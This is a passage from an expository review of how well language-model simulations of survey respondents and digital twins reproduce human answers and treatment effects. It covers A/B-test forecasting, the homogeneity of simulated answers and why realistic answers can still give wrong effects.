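A match rate can easily mislead, as a separate check by Zhu and colleagues shows. They tested whether each treatment's effect on people deciding alone varied with those people's traits. The human and simulated results agreed in 91 of 108 cases, but in all 91 neither showed a clear difference. The simulation missed all six clear differences in the human data and showed 11 that the human data did not. Always predicting "no difference" would have been correct in 102 cases.

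### Online A/B tests

An *A/B test* is a field experiment on a website. A company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page, usually the current one (A) or a changed one (B), and counts how many visitors buy something or sign up for each version. Forecasting the winner seems like a good task for a language model because researchers can give it the same pages the visitors saw.

Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested this on 330 A/B tests from a consulting agency's library of cases. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells such predictions and would benefit from good results, but most of the findings are unfavorable. For each test, Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, received screenshots of both versions and chose a winner 16 to 20 times. Dooskin reversed the order of the screenshots for half of these votes because the model tended to favor the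 second one.

Raw accuracy is a nearly useless measure of forecasting skill here. The changed version (B) won 76% of the library's tests that had a recorded winner, so a forecaster who always chose B would be right 76% of the time. New designs succeed much less often in live experimentation. According to Dooskin, only 10% to 20% of the changes that experts design at Google and Bing improve the main measure.

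Dooskin therefore used *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of answers the forecaster got right, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected from random guesses that pick A and B in the same proportions as the forecaster. A kappa of 1 means every answer was correct, and a kappa of 0 means accuracy was at chance level.

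For example, B had won 31 of the 33 tests in one batch. Gemini chose B in 27 tests and A in the other six, and was right on 25 (75.8%). Random choices in the same proportions would have had an expected accuracy of 78.0% ((27/33)(31/33) + (6/33)(2/33)), so kappa was (0.758 − 0.780)/(1 − 0.780), or −0.10. Always choosing B would have been right 93.9% of the time.

Over all 330 tests, Gemini's kappa was 0.14. However, 44% of the labels came from tests without a statistically significant difference, so many of the recorded winners were doubtful. On the 150 significant tests, kappa was 0.11 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.26), so the model may have had no skill. A larger Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was no better.

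Letting the model abstain seemed to help. Dooskin counted a prediction only if the gap between the votes for A and B was at least 60% of all votes, as with 16 votes to 4. Gemini then made predictions for about half the tests, and its kappa on the significant ones rose from 0.11 to 0.31. This gain is uncertain because the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.56 and Dooskin picked the threshold from four options after seeing the results. The planned check on a separate batch of 33 tests used a stricter rule, requiring a unanimous vote, and gave the kappa of −0.10. That batch was too small to refute the earlier gain, but it doesn't support it.

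Experts did no better. Dooskin gave 15 practitioners, each with at least two years' experience of A/B testing, 50 of the significant tests, half won by each version. They were right 48.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Their confident answers were right 49.3% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests. They still agreed with one another quite strongly, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.53.

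### Why agreement is not evidence

Agreement supports a conclusion only to the extent that the people who agree have separate reasons for it. Fifteen experts who pick the same page may all be applying the same piece of advice about web design, in which case they will all be wrong if that advice is wrong for this page.

A standard formula expresses this as an effective number of independent votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between their votes. For Dooskin's experts ρ was 0.54, so 15 of them were equivalent to 15/(1 + 14 × 0.54), or about 1.8, independent voters. Asking 100 would hardly help, because with that correlation the effective number can never exceed 1/0.54, or about 1.9.

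Pooling worked in the shovel example because the economists disagreed, and it helps little when people agree. The effective number of votes also doesn't measure whether the shared view is right. Two independent opinions would be valuable if they were usually correct, but the experts were correct half the time.

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, but each agreed with the actual winners at only about 0.2. On the 34 tests where both models' votes were unanimous, they always chose the same page. When Dooskin compared the unanimous predictions from the batch of 33 with an earlier run, all 31 overlapping answers were identical, although the model did no better than chance on that batch. In one test, all 36 votes from two panels went to an interactive signup process, which lost to a plain signup page.

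Dooskin concludes that experts and models have absorbed the same folk wisdom about what ought to win. That is plausible, since models learn from what practitioners write. But the figures show only that agreement exists within each group, not between experts and models. Running the model on the 50 tests the experts took, and checking whether it made the same mistakes, would test the idea directly.

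### Matching experts in success and in failure

"As accurate as experts" can therefore describe two very different situations. In the anger experiment that Lippert and colleagues used, GPT-4 and the researchers both ranked the effects well, because common knowledge about angry people was enough to do so. A researcher with a similar problem could reasonably use a model instead of an expert panel, at least to rank the effects.

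In megastudies and A/B tests, models roughly match experts because both predict the results poorly. The options differ little, and their designers have already used whatever expertise could distinguish them. Combining a model's forecasts with experts' will help only if they make different errors. In the archive of survey experiments, averaging GPT-4's forecasts with laypeople's was more accurate than using either alone, but the same may not hold for tests of web pages.

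Vivalt argues that when decision-makers have no trial to consult, a model's forecast only has to be better than a human's. That standard is sensible when someone has to make the decision anyway. But beating experts who do no better than chance may take very little skill, and a website owner can usually run the test. If the owner can't, choosing the cheaper version is at least as defensible as following a confident forecast.

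## How simulated respondents differ from real ones

Most of the tests so far judged simulations by the treatment effects they produced. Researchers can also compare simulated answers directly with people's answers to the same questions. These comparisons help explain why simulated effects are often the wrong size, and they matter to anyone who wants to use a silicon sample as a survey.

In 2024, James Bisbee and co-authors published an early comparison of simulated respondents with the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. According to *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025), the simulated respondents' average opinions could resemble those in the survey, but their answers varied less than people's did. The relationships between personal characteristics and opinions were also often wrong, and sometimes ran in the opposite direction. Later studies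 have found similar problems in newer models and measured them more precisely.

### Four forms of homogeneity

Simulated respondents can resemble one another too closely in several ways, each with its own measure.

| Form | Common measure |
|---|---|
| Too little spread | SD of the simulated answers to a question, divided by the SD of human answers |
| Too much agreement within a group | Share of the group that gives its most common answer |
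| Too tight a link between answers | Correlation between respondents' answers to different questions |
| Exaggerated differences between groups | Share of the variance in answers that group membership explains |

A simulation can pass the first check and fail the others. Suppose half of the control group in the shovel experiment are Democrats, who give the price increase an average rating of 25, and half are Republicans, who give it an average of 35. If the standard deviation of all the ratings is 25, their variance is 625, and the difference between the party averages accounts for 25 of that, or 4%.

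Now suppose a simulation puts the party averages at 7 and 53, with a variance of only 96 within each party. The gap between the averages contributes 529, so the overall variance is again 625. The simulation has exactly the right overall average (30) and SD (25), so a researcher who checked only those figures would not notice that party now explains 85% of the variance.

### Too little spread

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, calculated the ratio of simulated to human standard deviations in four public datasets. The median ratio was 0.49 in a collection of social science experiments, 0.58 and 0.63 in two studies of digital twins, and 0.99 for four political questions that GPT-3 had answered. The lowest ratio may be partly due to the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output. Ahn and colleagues set it to zero, so the model always gave its most likely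 answer.

In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) built a simulated respondent from each of the 1,271 people who took a Baltimore survey in 2025. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's demographic details and earlier answers, 258 questions in all, and had it answer 22 questions that were new to the 2026 survey. They registered the predictions before that survey began, which avoided any risk of contamination from its results, and then compared them with the answers of 1,161 residents.

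The simulation ranked the 22 questions by average answer in a similar order to the human respondents, with a rank correlation of 0.71. On a scale from 0 to 1, its averages were within 0.10 of the human averages for 14 of the questions. Ten of the questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, but leaving them out raised the correlation to 0.80, so the model doesn't seem to have relied on old results.

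The simulation was much worse at predicting how much people would disagree. The rank correlation between simulated and real variance was 0.31, which was not statistically significant, and the average variance was 0.06 in the simulation, compared with 0.10 for people. Sampling error in the survey can't explain the low correlation, because when Bafna and colleagues split the residents randomly into halves, the two halves ranked the questions by variance almost identically (a correlation of 0.92).

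On 20 of the 22 questions, the distribution of simulated answers differed significantly from the human one. For example, 85% of simulated respondents said they walked "a few times a week", compared with 16% of people, and every simulated respondent said they never cycled. They were also too well informed. Only 4% knew nothing about a neighborhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of real residents.

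A survey designer could still use such a simulation to spot questions that nearly everyone will answer at the same end of the scale. It is less useful for finding questions that divide people, which are often the ones the designer most wants to find.

### How too little spread distorts sample sizes

Researchers often choose a sample size from the expected effect in standard deviations (SDs). If simulated responses vary too little, they can make this effect look larger than it is and lead researchers to run an experiment that is far too small. An experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d SDs at the usual 5% significance level.

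Suppose adding a sentence to the shovel story raises human ratings by 2 points, and those ratings have an SD of 25. A simulation forecasts an effect of 4 points, and its simulated ratings have an SD of 12. These errors are realistic. GPT-4's simulated effects in the archive of 70 survey experiments were, on average, nearly twice the right size, and an SD ratio of 12/25 is close to the lowest median that Ahn and colleagues found.

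| | Effect (points) | SD (points) | Effect in SD units | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | 2,500 |
| Only the effect is wrong | 4 | 25 | 0.16 | 625 |
| Only the spread is wrong | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 576 |
| Both are wrong | 4 | 12 | 0.33 | 144 |

The two errors contribute about equally, and together they make the experiment about 17 times too small. With 144 people per group, it has only about a 10% chance of detecting the true effect. If it finds a significant increase, the estimate must be at least 5.8 points, nearly three times the true effect. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the simulation had correctly predicted a large effect.

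The error in the spread is much easier to fix. Answers from 50 people are usually enough to estimate the SD to within about 10%, and many standard questions have a published SD. With the human SD of 25, the study needs 625 people per group to detect the forecast difference of 4 points. Multiplying the forecast by 0.56, the correction factor from the archive, raises that number to about 2,000.

### Agreement within groups

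Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 about abortion and unauthorized immigration. The models answered as members of 395 groups, each defined by sex, race, education and religion. The team calculated the probability that each model assigned to each answer option instead of collecting individual answers.

On abortion, more than 95% of the answers were the same in 80% of GPT-4's groups and 40% of the human groups in the 2020 election survey. On immigration, this was true of nearly 100% of GPT-4's groups and 30% of the human groups. The largest Llama model gave similar results to GPT-4. The two smaller Llama models were no more uniform than people on abortion by this measure, although their answers varied less than people's overall.

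The human figures probably overstate how much people agree, because the survey's 6,475 respondents are split into groups that average only about 16 people, and a group with one respondent is always unanimous. The real gap between models and people is therefore probably larger than the measured gap.

The answers also depended on how much detail the profiles contained. When the profiles included sex, race and education, GPT-4's most common answer for the whole population was that abortion should always be a woman's choice. When the profiles also included religion, the most common answer was that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. In a real survey, dividing the same respondents into smaller groups cannot change the overall result.

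### Links between answers

People's views on climate policy usually only weakly predict their views on health care for veterans, but the link is much stronger in simulated respondents. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) compared three models with three American surveys and found that simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as human ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of the three, differed most from people. However, it answered all of a respondent's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

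Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, avoided that problem by asking every question separately. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini the profiles of 14,000 people from 28 countries in the European Social Survey, then compared the answers to 15 questions with those of the same people. To measure how many independent patterns the answers contained, they used the *participation ratio*:

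PR = (Σ<sub>k</sub> λ<sub>k</sub>)² / Σ<sub>k</sub> λ<sub>k</sub>²

The λ<sub>k</sub> are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between questions, and each gives the variance along one independent dimension. For 15 questions, the ratio is 15 if the answers are uncorrelated and 1 if a single trait determines them all. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. A campaign using such a simulation to look for voters with an unusual mix of opinions would therefore find too few.

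### Differences between groups

On many questions, language models exaggerate the differences between social groups, although a common worry is that they blur them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models from Anthropic and Meta on the General Social Survey, a major survey of American attitudes, and on the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the simulations. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and 60% to 69% for the models.

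The larger models exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smallest one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also calculated that a company or campaign using the simulations to find the group that held a view most strongly would choose the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases.

The direction of a group difference is easier to predict than its size. In the Baltimore test, GPT-4.1 correctly predicted whether city or county residents would give higher answers on 86% of the questions. The rank correlation between predicted and actual differences was 0.88, but it fell to 0.48 when Bafna and colleagues ignored direction and ranked only the sizes. The simulation's ranking of differences between conservatives and liberals barely correlated with the actual ranking (0.08), although these differences were so small in Baltimore that even the rankings from two halves of the human sample correlated only weakly.

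### Digital twins

A demographic profile leaves out most of what makes one person differ from another, so a richer description might help. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues built digital twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The twins reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a score of 85% would mean that the twins matched 68%.

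Twins built only from demographic facts scored about 70%, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), so the interviews appear to have added useful information. In a later version of the study, twins built from interviews scored 83%, those built from surveys scored 82%, and those built from both scored 86%.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) noted that the data behind the 85% are not public, and that nobody outside the original team can check how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions. They ran a broader test, using twins built from a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans had answered over 500 questions about personality, reasoning, finances and other subjects. Of these people, 1,784 took part in 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, and GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, answered the same questions.

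| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, measured as a share of the scale. Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers barely improved accuracy, but it did help the model tell people apart, which the correlation measures. Suppose two people rate the shovel price at 20 and 40. If twins based only on demographics both answer 30, each is off by 10 points. If twins based on the fuller data answer 30 and 50, each is still off by 10 points, but they rank the two people correctly.

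A correlation of about 0.2 is still weak. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and several other settings, but the highest correlation they found was 0.232. The average answer of all the twins also differed from the human average by 0.35 SD on a typical outcome. They estimate that surveying ten people would be about as inaccurate.

The first of the five distortions they describe is *insufficient individuation*. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.252 from those of their human counterparts, but by only 0.175 from those GPT-4.1 gave with no personal information.

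The second is *stereotyping*, because the twins' answers were closer still (0.132) to those of versions built from demographic facts alone. These distances are weaker evidence than they seem. People's answers are partly inconsistent, so even an excellent twin would differ somewhat from its human counterpart, whereas two sets of answers from the same model share many of the same errors.

*Representation bias* means that the twins were more accurate for some people than for others. They did better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. For moderates, this may be because the twins' answers cluster near the middle of the scale, where moderates' own answers tend to fall.

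Peng and colleagues also found ideological biases. Compared with their human counterparts, the twins trusted other people more, were more willing to pay taxes for health care and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm. Columbia DAPLab, a research group that includes some of the same people, reports in a related project summary that richer descriptions can make simulated answers more progressive.

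The last distortion is *hyper-rationality*. The twins answered factual questions almost perfectly and did not reproduce some well-known errors of judgment. They showed a strong tendency to stick with a default option in a classic experiment, but none in a newly designed version. The model had probably recognized the classic version, so tests based on famous experiments may make twins look more human than they are.

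### The average answer instead of the person's own

Digital twins can score well without capturing much about anyone, because on many questions most people give similar answers. Ahn and colleagues separated these two sources of accuracy by dividing person p's answer to question i into four parts:

y<sub>pi</sub> = m<sub>i</sub> + a<sub>p</sub> + b<sub>pi</sub> + e<sub>pi</sub>

Here m<sub>i</sub> is the average answer to the question, and a<sub>p</sub> is the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others. The term b<sub>pi</sub> is the person's lasting view on this question, and e<sub>pi</sub> is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. For example, a woman who owns a hardware store might rate the shovel price at 70 when the average is 30, although her other opinions are typical. Most of that 40-point difference is b<sub>pi</sub>.

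Ahn and colleagues estimated each source of variation from 49 questions that about 2,000 people had answered twice. After removing each question's average, they found that lasting views on particular questions accounted for 54.8% of the remaining variance, general tendencies for 6.4%, and noise for 38.8%. The twins captured only about a tenth of the variation in these lasting views, while people's own earlier answers captured 58%. Human inconsistency is therefore not the main reason the twins failed.

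The average answer of other people predicted each person's answer more accurately than the language model did in all four of Ahn's datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In the dataset behind the Columbia twins, the average answer was 92.6% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers, and the twins were 89.0% as accurate. A high relative score like Park's 85% is therefore weak evidence that a twin captures the individual, unless the twin also predicts better than the average answer does.

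The rule has an advantage because it uses other people's answers to the same question. A researcher with a new question has no such answers, so a model that can predict the average is useful. In the 19 Columbia studies, the twins' average answers correlated with the human averages at 0.77 across questions. This correlation is not evidence that each twin resembles a particular person.

More detailed profiles helped a little. In the same studies, the share of individual differences that GPT-4.1 explained rose from 0.1% with no personal information to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record. A conventional statistical model explained 9.0% with the same records, but it was also trained on other people's answers to each question. The records therefore contain more relevant information than GPT-4.1 used, though most of a person's views on specific questions may not be in them.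 The twins did much better on questions about policies than on other subjects, perhaps because the earlier answers were more relevant to those questions.

Basing simulations on interviews doesn't necessarily make them accurate for individuals. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed knowledge workers about their work, then had simulated versions of them evaluate ideas for AI products. The simulations matched the overall distribution of opinions but did not reproduce individual workers' views.

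### Possible causes

One explanation is that language models give the most likely answer. Suppose 60% of a group hold opinion A and 40% hold opinion B. A model predicting the opinion of a randomly chosen member will be right most often if it always answers A. It will then be right 60% of the time, compared with 52% if it answers A 60% of the time and B the rest. Li and colleagues suggest that training models for accuracy therefore pushes them toward the majority view.

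Li's explanation depends on what the training rewards. A model's basic training scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. If 60% of people answer A and 40% answer B, the model scores best under that rule by giving A and B those same probabilities, which would preserve the disagreement. The explanation fits better with later training that rewards a single good answer, or with a temperature of zero.

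*Preference training*, in which developers adjust a model toward the responses that people rate highly, is one such later stage. Suchecki and Florès cite Kirk and co-authors (2024), who found that it significantly reduced the diversity of a model's output. GPT-3, which OpenAI originally released without preference training, had almost exactly the human spread in Ahn's comparison. This also hints at such an effect, but the result covers only four questions, and Suchecki and Florès caution that nobody has shown that preference training caused the narrow spread in the models they tested.

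A third possible cause is unrepresentative training text. Some people write far more online than others, and some opinions spread more widely. This could easily bias a model's estimate of a group's average opinion, and it may explain why twins work better for educated people. It explains the near-unanimity within simulated groups less convincingly, because text from a skewed set of writers would still contain plenty of disagreement.

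Suchecki and Florès give the most detailed account of how the different forms of homogeneity are related. They argue that models rely too heavily on the profile, a problem they call *over-determination*. Each profile contained 31 facts, including the person's country, age, health and personal values. These facts explained 19% of the variance in people's answers. The variance they explained in Gemini's answers was equal to 62% of the total variance in people's answers, and the figure for GPT-5-mini was 47%.

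A model that gave the true average answer for each profile would not exaggerate the differences between profiles, but its answers would have only 19% of the human variance. Gemini's answers had 87%, so Gemini must have made the profiles differ much more than they really do. Simulated groups can therefore vary too little internally and differ too much from each other.

Over-determination describes how the models use a profile but doesn't explain why. An experiment with GPT-5-mini shows that over-determination is hard to remove. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential facts for each answer, the variation due to the profile fell by about half, but the model relied more on some of the remaining facts. When they withheld only the most influential fact, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

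### Remedies

Adding randomness is the simplest remedy, but it makes simulated respondents inconsistent rather than different from one another. Real people mostly give the same answer when asked again ten days later. Bang and colleagues tried a higher temperature, instructions to give more varied answers, and invented life stories. All three weakened the excessive correlations, but on Qwen, an open-weight model, they also reduced the consistency of repeated answers to between 33% and 59% of the human level. When the team forced the simulated respondents to answer consistently, the improvement in the correlations disappeared.

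Asking the same simulated respondent a question many times reproduces little of the variation among real people. For GPT-5-mini, Suchecki and Florès found that the variation between repeated answers was only 12% of the human variation that the profile leaves unexplained.

Asking a model for a distribution (a probability for every answer option) instead of a single answer works much better for group totals. Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured the gap between simulated and human distributions on a scale where 0 means they are identical. On the American survey, asking for a distribution reduced the gap from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. The improvement was also large on the World Values Survey, although the smallest model usually failed to return a valid distribution.

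This method corrects the overall distribution but not the other errors. The models still exaggerated the differences between groups and gave less probability to each person's actual answer than a simple prediction from demographic data did. If a researcher creates individual respondents by drawing each answer separately from its distribution, the answers to different questions may also be too weakly correlated.

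Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, found a similar pattern in 14 models designed to return probabilities instead of text. On a Lithuanian workplace survey, the average probabilities were much closer to the human distributions than rounded answers were. But the probabilities predicted individuals' answers less accurately than the answer frequencies of other employees did. The profiles contained little useful information, though, since even a statistical model fitted to real answers improved on those frequencies by only 1%.

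Newer models have not solved the problem so far. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also compared successive versions of 10 families of text-generating models. The newest version did clearly worse than an earlier one in five families and clearly better in none.

Li and colleagues propose simulating many narrow groups and weighting their answers by each group's share of the population. This can restore some variety, but they show that dividing the population into smaller groups can change the most common answer. A researcher would need human data to know which level of detail to trust.

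The most promising approach gives simulated respondents lasting differences from one another. Bang and colleagues assigned each respondent a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values and specific issues on which the respondent departs from the party line. Respondents with little interest in politics departed from it more often, as real voters do. Because these traits stay the same from question to question, they add variety without making the answers random. The team then adjusted the answers to match known totals for each party. Fine-tuning on human answers is another way to widen the spread of responses.

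On one American survey, respondents simulated this way with Qwen were 95% as consistent as people. Their correlations were closer to the human ones than those of any other method with similar consistency, but the error was still about 1.5 times the difference between two human samples. The adjustment to party totals also requires human answers to the same questions, which a researcher with a new question does not have.

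## Why realistic answers can give wrong treatment effects

Simulated answers can become more like people's answers without giving more accurate treatment effects. *Statistical realism* is how closely simulated answers match people's answers in averages, spread and group differences. Researchers can measure it with an ordinary survey, whereas checking a simulated effect requires an experiment on people. Many researchers therefore treat realistic answers as evidence that a simulation can forecast effects.

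### Which errors cancel

Suppose a simulation's average is off by b<sub>0</sub> points in the control group and by b<sub>1</sub> points in the treatment group. Then

simulated effect = true effect + (b<sub>1</sub> − b<sub>0</sub>)

An error changes the estimated treatment effect only if it differs between the groups. The earlier simulation of the shovel experiment put the groups at 45 and 49 instead of 30 and 34. Both errors were 15 points, so the 4-point effect was still right. The simulation that put both groups at 32 missed the whole effect because it was 2 points too high for the control group and 2 points too low for the treatment group. If it had put the treatment group at 31, the effect would have had the wrong sign.

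Realistic averages guarantee an accurate treatment effect only if their errors are much smaller than the effect. Many experiments have effects of only a few points, so most simulations are probably not precise enough.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, worked out when simulated answers are good enough. They borrowed the idea of a surrogate endpoint from medicine, where a quick measurement such as blood pressure can stand in for a later outcome such as a heart attack. Let W be the condition, X a person's profile, Y the person's answer and Y* the simulated answer. Their main condition, called surrogacy, is

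Y ⊥ W | X, Y*

In words, once a researcher knows the profile and the simulated answer, knowing the condition adds no information about the person's answer. A simulation that answers the shovel story the same way with and without the added sentence fails this test, because its answers contain no information about the sentence's effect. A simulation that gives answers 15 points too high in both groups could pass, because a researcher who knows this can subtract 15. The relation between simulated and human answers must also hold in the new experiment, and nobody can confirm that for a new intervention without human data.

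Using an archive of headline tests by the website Upworthy, Persson and colleagues found that uncorrected model answers recovered only 39% of the human treatment effect.

### A test with climate messages

Li and Ji measured realism and effect accuracy in the same simulations, using a climate experiment from *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024). Participants received one of 11 interventions or read a literary passage as a control. In one intervention, participants were told that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that the Earth is warming, mainly because of human activity. In another, they were asked to write a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years.

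The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for nine policies, and action, and Li and Ji put all three on scales from 0 to 100. To measure action, the experimenters offered participants a voluntary task that could get up to eight trees planted. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* describes the task as cognitively demanding screening for combinations of numbers.

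Li and Ji simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries, using each person's age, education, possessions, politics and other details. They used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are small, inexpensive and now well behind the best models. For comparison, they fitted two kinds of regression to similar information. In the table, answer error is the average distance between a predicted and an actual answer. Effect error is the average distance between a predicted and a measured effect, calculated for each intervention in each country.

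| | Answer error, regressions | Answer error, language models | Effect error, regressions | Effect error, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 15.3–15.4 | 16.0–18.0 | 3.0 | 6.5–12.5 |
| Policy support | 13.9–14.1 | 15.2–17.2 | 2.9 | 3.3–6.5 |
| Action | 39.7–41.5 | 40.7–43.2 | 7.0–7.2 | 8.4–16.4 |
| All three | 23.0–23.7 | 24.3–26.1 | 4.3–4.4 | 8.7–9.4 |

The language models' errors in predicting answers were on average 1.07 times as large as the regressions', but their errors in predicting treatment effects were 2.10 times as large. A researcher who checked only the answers would have found the two approaches almost equally accurate.

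The comparison was unfair as a forecasting test because Li and Ji fitted the regressions to participants from this experiment, including those who had received the interventions. This gave the regressions information about the results that the language models lacked. The comparison still shows that methods with similar errors in predicting answers can have very different errors in predicting treatment effects. This can happen because most of the error in predicting answers comes from differences between individuals that neither method can predict, and those differences largely average out when a researcher compares groups.

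Realistic answers in a country were also a poor guide to whether the simulated effects there were accurate. The rank correlation between answer error and effect error was 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.19. For GPT-4o-mini, three of the ten countries with the smallest answer errors were also among the ten with the smallest effect errors, compared with 1.6 expected by chance.

Imprecise human data probably weakened this correlation. With 62 countries and 12 conditions, each country had about 80 participants per condition. If belief ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, sampling error alone would put a measured effect about 3 points from its true value on average, which is roughly the regressions' entire effect error for belief. The true correlation between realism and accuracy could therefore be stronger than 0.10, although there is no evidence in these data that it is strong.

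*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) cites a similar result for digital twins. Across 11 behavioral economics experiments, the twins predicted individuals' answers accurately but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects.

### Choosing a prompt for realism

The danger is that researchers will choose a prompt because its answers look realistic. Li and Ji tried choosing prompts this way with 5,093 control participants, as a researcher would have to do before anyone had measured the effects. They then tested two prompts on the full sample. One showed the model the real answers of six similar people from the same country and condition. The other had the model infer the person's values and sense of obligation before answering.

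The prompt with examples gave the most realistic answers for all three models, but it increased the effect error in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude, the error on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The reasoning prompt reduced the effect error in 8 of the 9 combinations and lowered the overall error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, but it did not reliably make the answers more realistic.

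It is unclear why the examples reduced accuracy so much. Six people are too few to reveal an effect of a few points, but an error of 44 points is strange given that the examples included real answers from people who had received the intervention. Part of the result may be specific to these small models or to the way the prompt presented the examples.

Li and Ji repeated the analysis on two other climate experiments. One tested six ways of protecting people against disinformation, with 5,948 participants in 12 countries. The other tested two messages about scientific consensus, with 14,837 participants in 27 countries.

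| Experiment | Prompt | Answer error | Effect error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Basic | 28.1 | 26.5 |
| Disinformation | With examples | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| Disinformation | With reasoning | 29.7 | 4.3 |
| Consensus | Basic | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Consensus | With examples | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Consensus | With reasoning | 11.5 | 2.9 |

In both experiments, the prompt with the least realistic answers gave the most accurate effects, though the difference was tiny in the consensus experiment. The examples improved on the basic prompt in the disinformation experiment, so they did not always do harm. The contrast with the regressions did not recur either, because the language models did worse than the regressions on both measures in the disinformation experiment and about as well on both in the consensus experiment. The finding that held up best is therefore the narrower one that the best prompt cannot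 be identified by how realistic its answers are.

### Beliefs and actions

In the human data, people who believed in climate change were only slightly more likely to do tedious work to get trees planted (a correlation of 0.11). In GPT-4o-mini's simulations, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with examples and 0.75 with reasoning, even though the model answered the questions about each outcome separately.

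Such a strong link could distort estimated treatment effects, because if a model derives a person's actions from their beliefs, a message that changes beliefs will appear to change actions too. Across countries, an intervention's effect on belief was almost uncorrelated with its effect on action in people (−0.03), but the correlation was 0.82 in the model's simulated answers with the reasoning prompt.

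Li and Ji tested this explanation by editing three of the interventions. When they reversed the argument of the consensus message, so that it attributed warming to natural cycles, GPT-4o-mini's overestimate of the effect fell by 4.5 points for belief and 3.7 for policy support. The changes in its estimates for action did not match the changes in the argument. Those estimates fell by 0.4 points when Li and Ji only reworded the message, rose by 3.5 when they removed the persuasive content and fell by 1.3 when they reversed the argument. The test measures how sensitive the model is to an argument, but it can't show whether people would respond the same way, because no people read the edited messages.

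Next, the team told the model to infer attitudes and behavior separately. This increased the error on action by 2.3 to 3.4 points for all three interventions. Telling the model that behavior usually changes less than attitudes reduced the error by 2.1 points for the consensus message, but increased it by 8.1 points for an exercise in which people write to themselves from the future.

The excess link between belief and action is real, but it explains only part of the problem, since the reasoning prompt produced both the strongest link and the most accurate effects. The share of the error that comes from action is also easy to overstate, because two of the three models made their largest effect errors there in absolute terms. Relative to the regressions, the language models did worst on belief, where their errors were about 3 times as large, compared with 1.9 times for action.

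Li and Ji also suggest that some interventions depend on experience that a text cannot supply. A participant who writes to a child may think of a particular child for several minutes, while the model only reads the instruction. This explanation is plausible, and the writing exercises were harder to simulate than messages about social norms. But comparing a few interventions cannot show that missing experience was the reason.

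### When a treatment changes the imagined person

Gui and Toubia offer a more general explanation, which applies to attitudes as well as actions. They had GPT-4o-mini play a grocery shopper considering one of 40 products, at prices from zero to twice the usual price. When they raised the price in the prompt and asked about other details, the model gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiration date.

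These links make sense in ordinary data. A high price often means an expensive store or a period of inflation, in which other prices are high too. An experiment is supposed to change one price and nothing else. Gui and Toubia express this as the difference between P(purchase | price) and P(purchase | do(price)), where "do" means that someone has set the price. A language model learns mostly from text about a world in which nobody set prices at random, so it may estimate the first quantity when the researcher wants the second.

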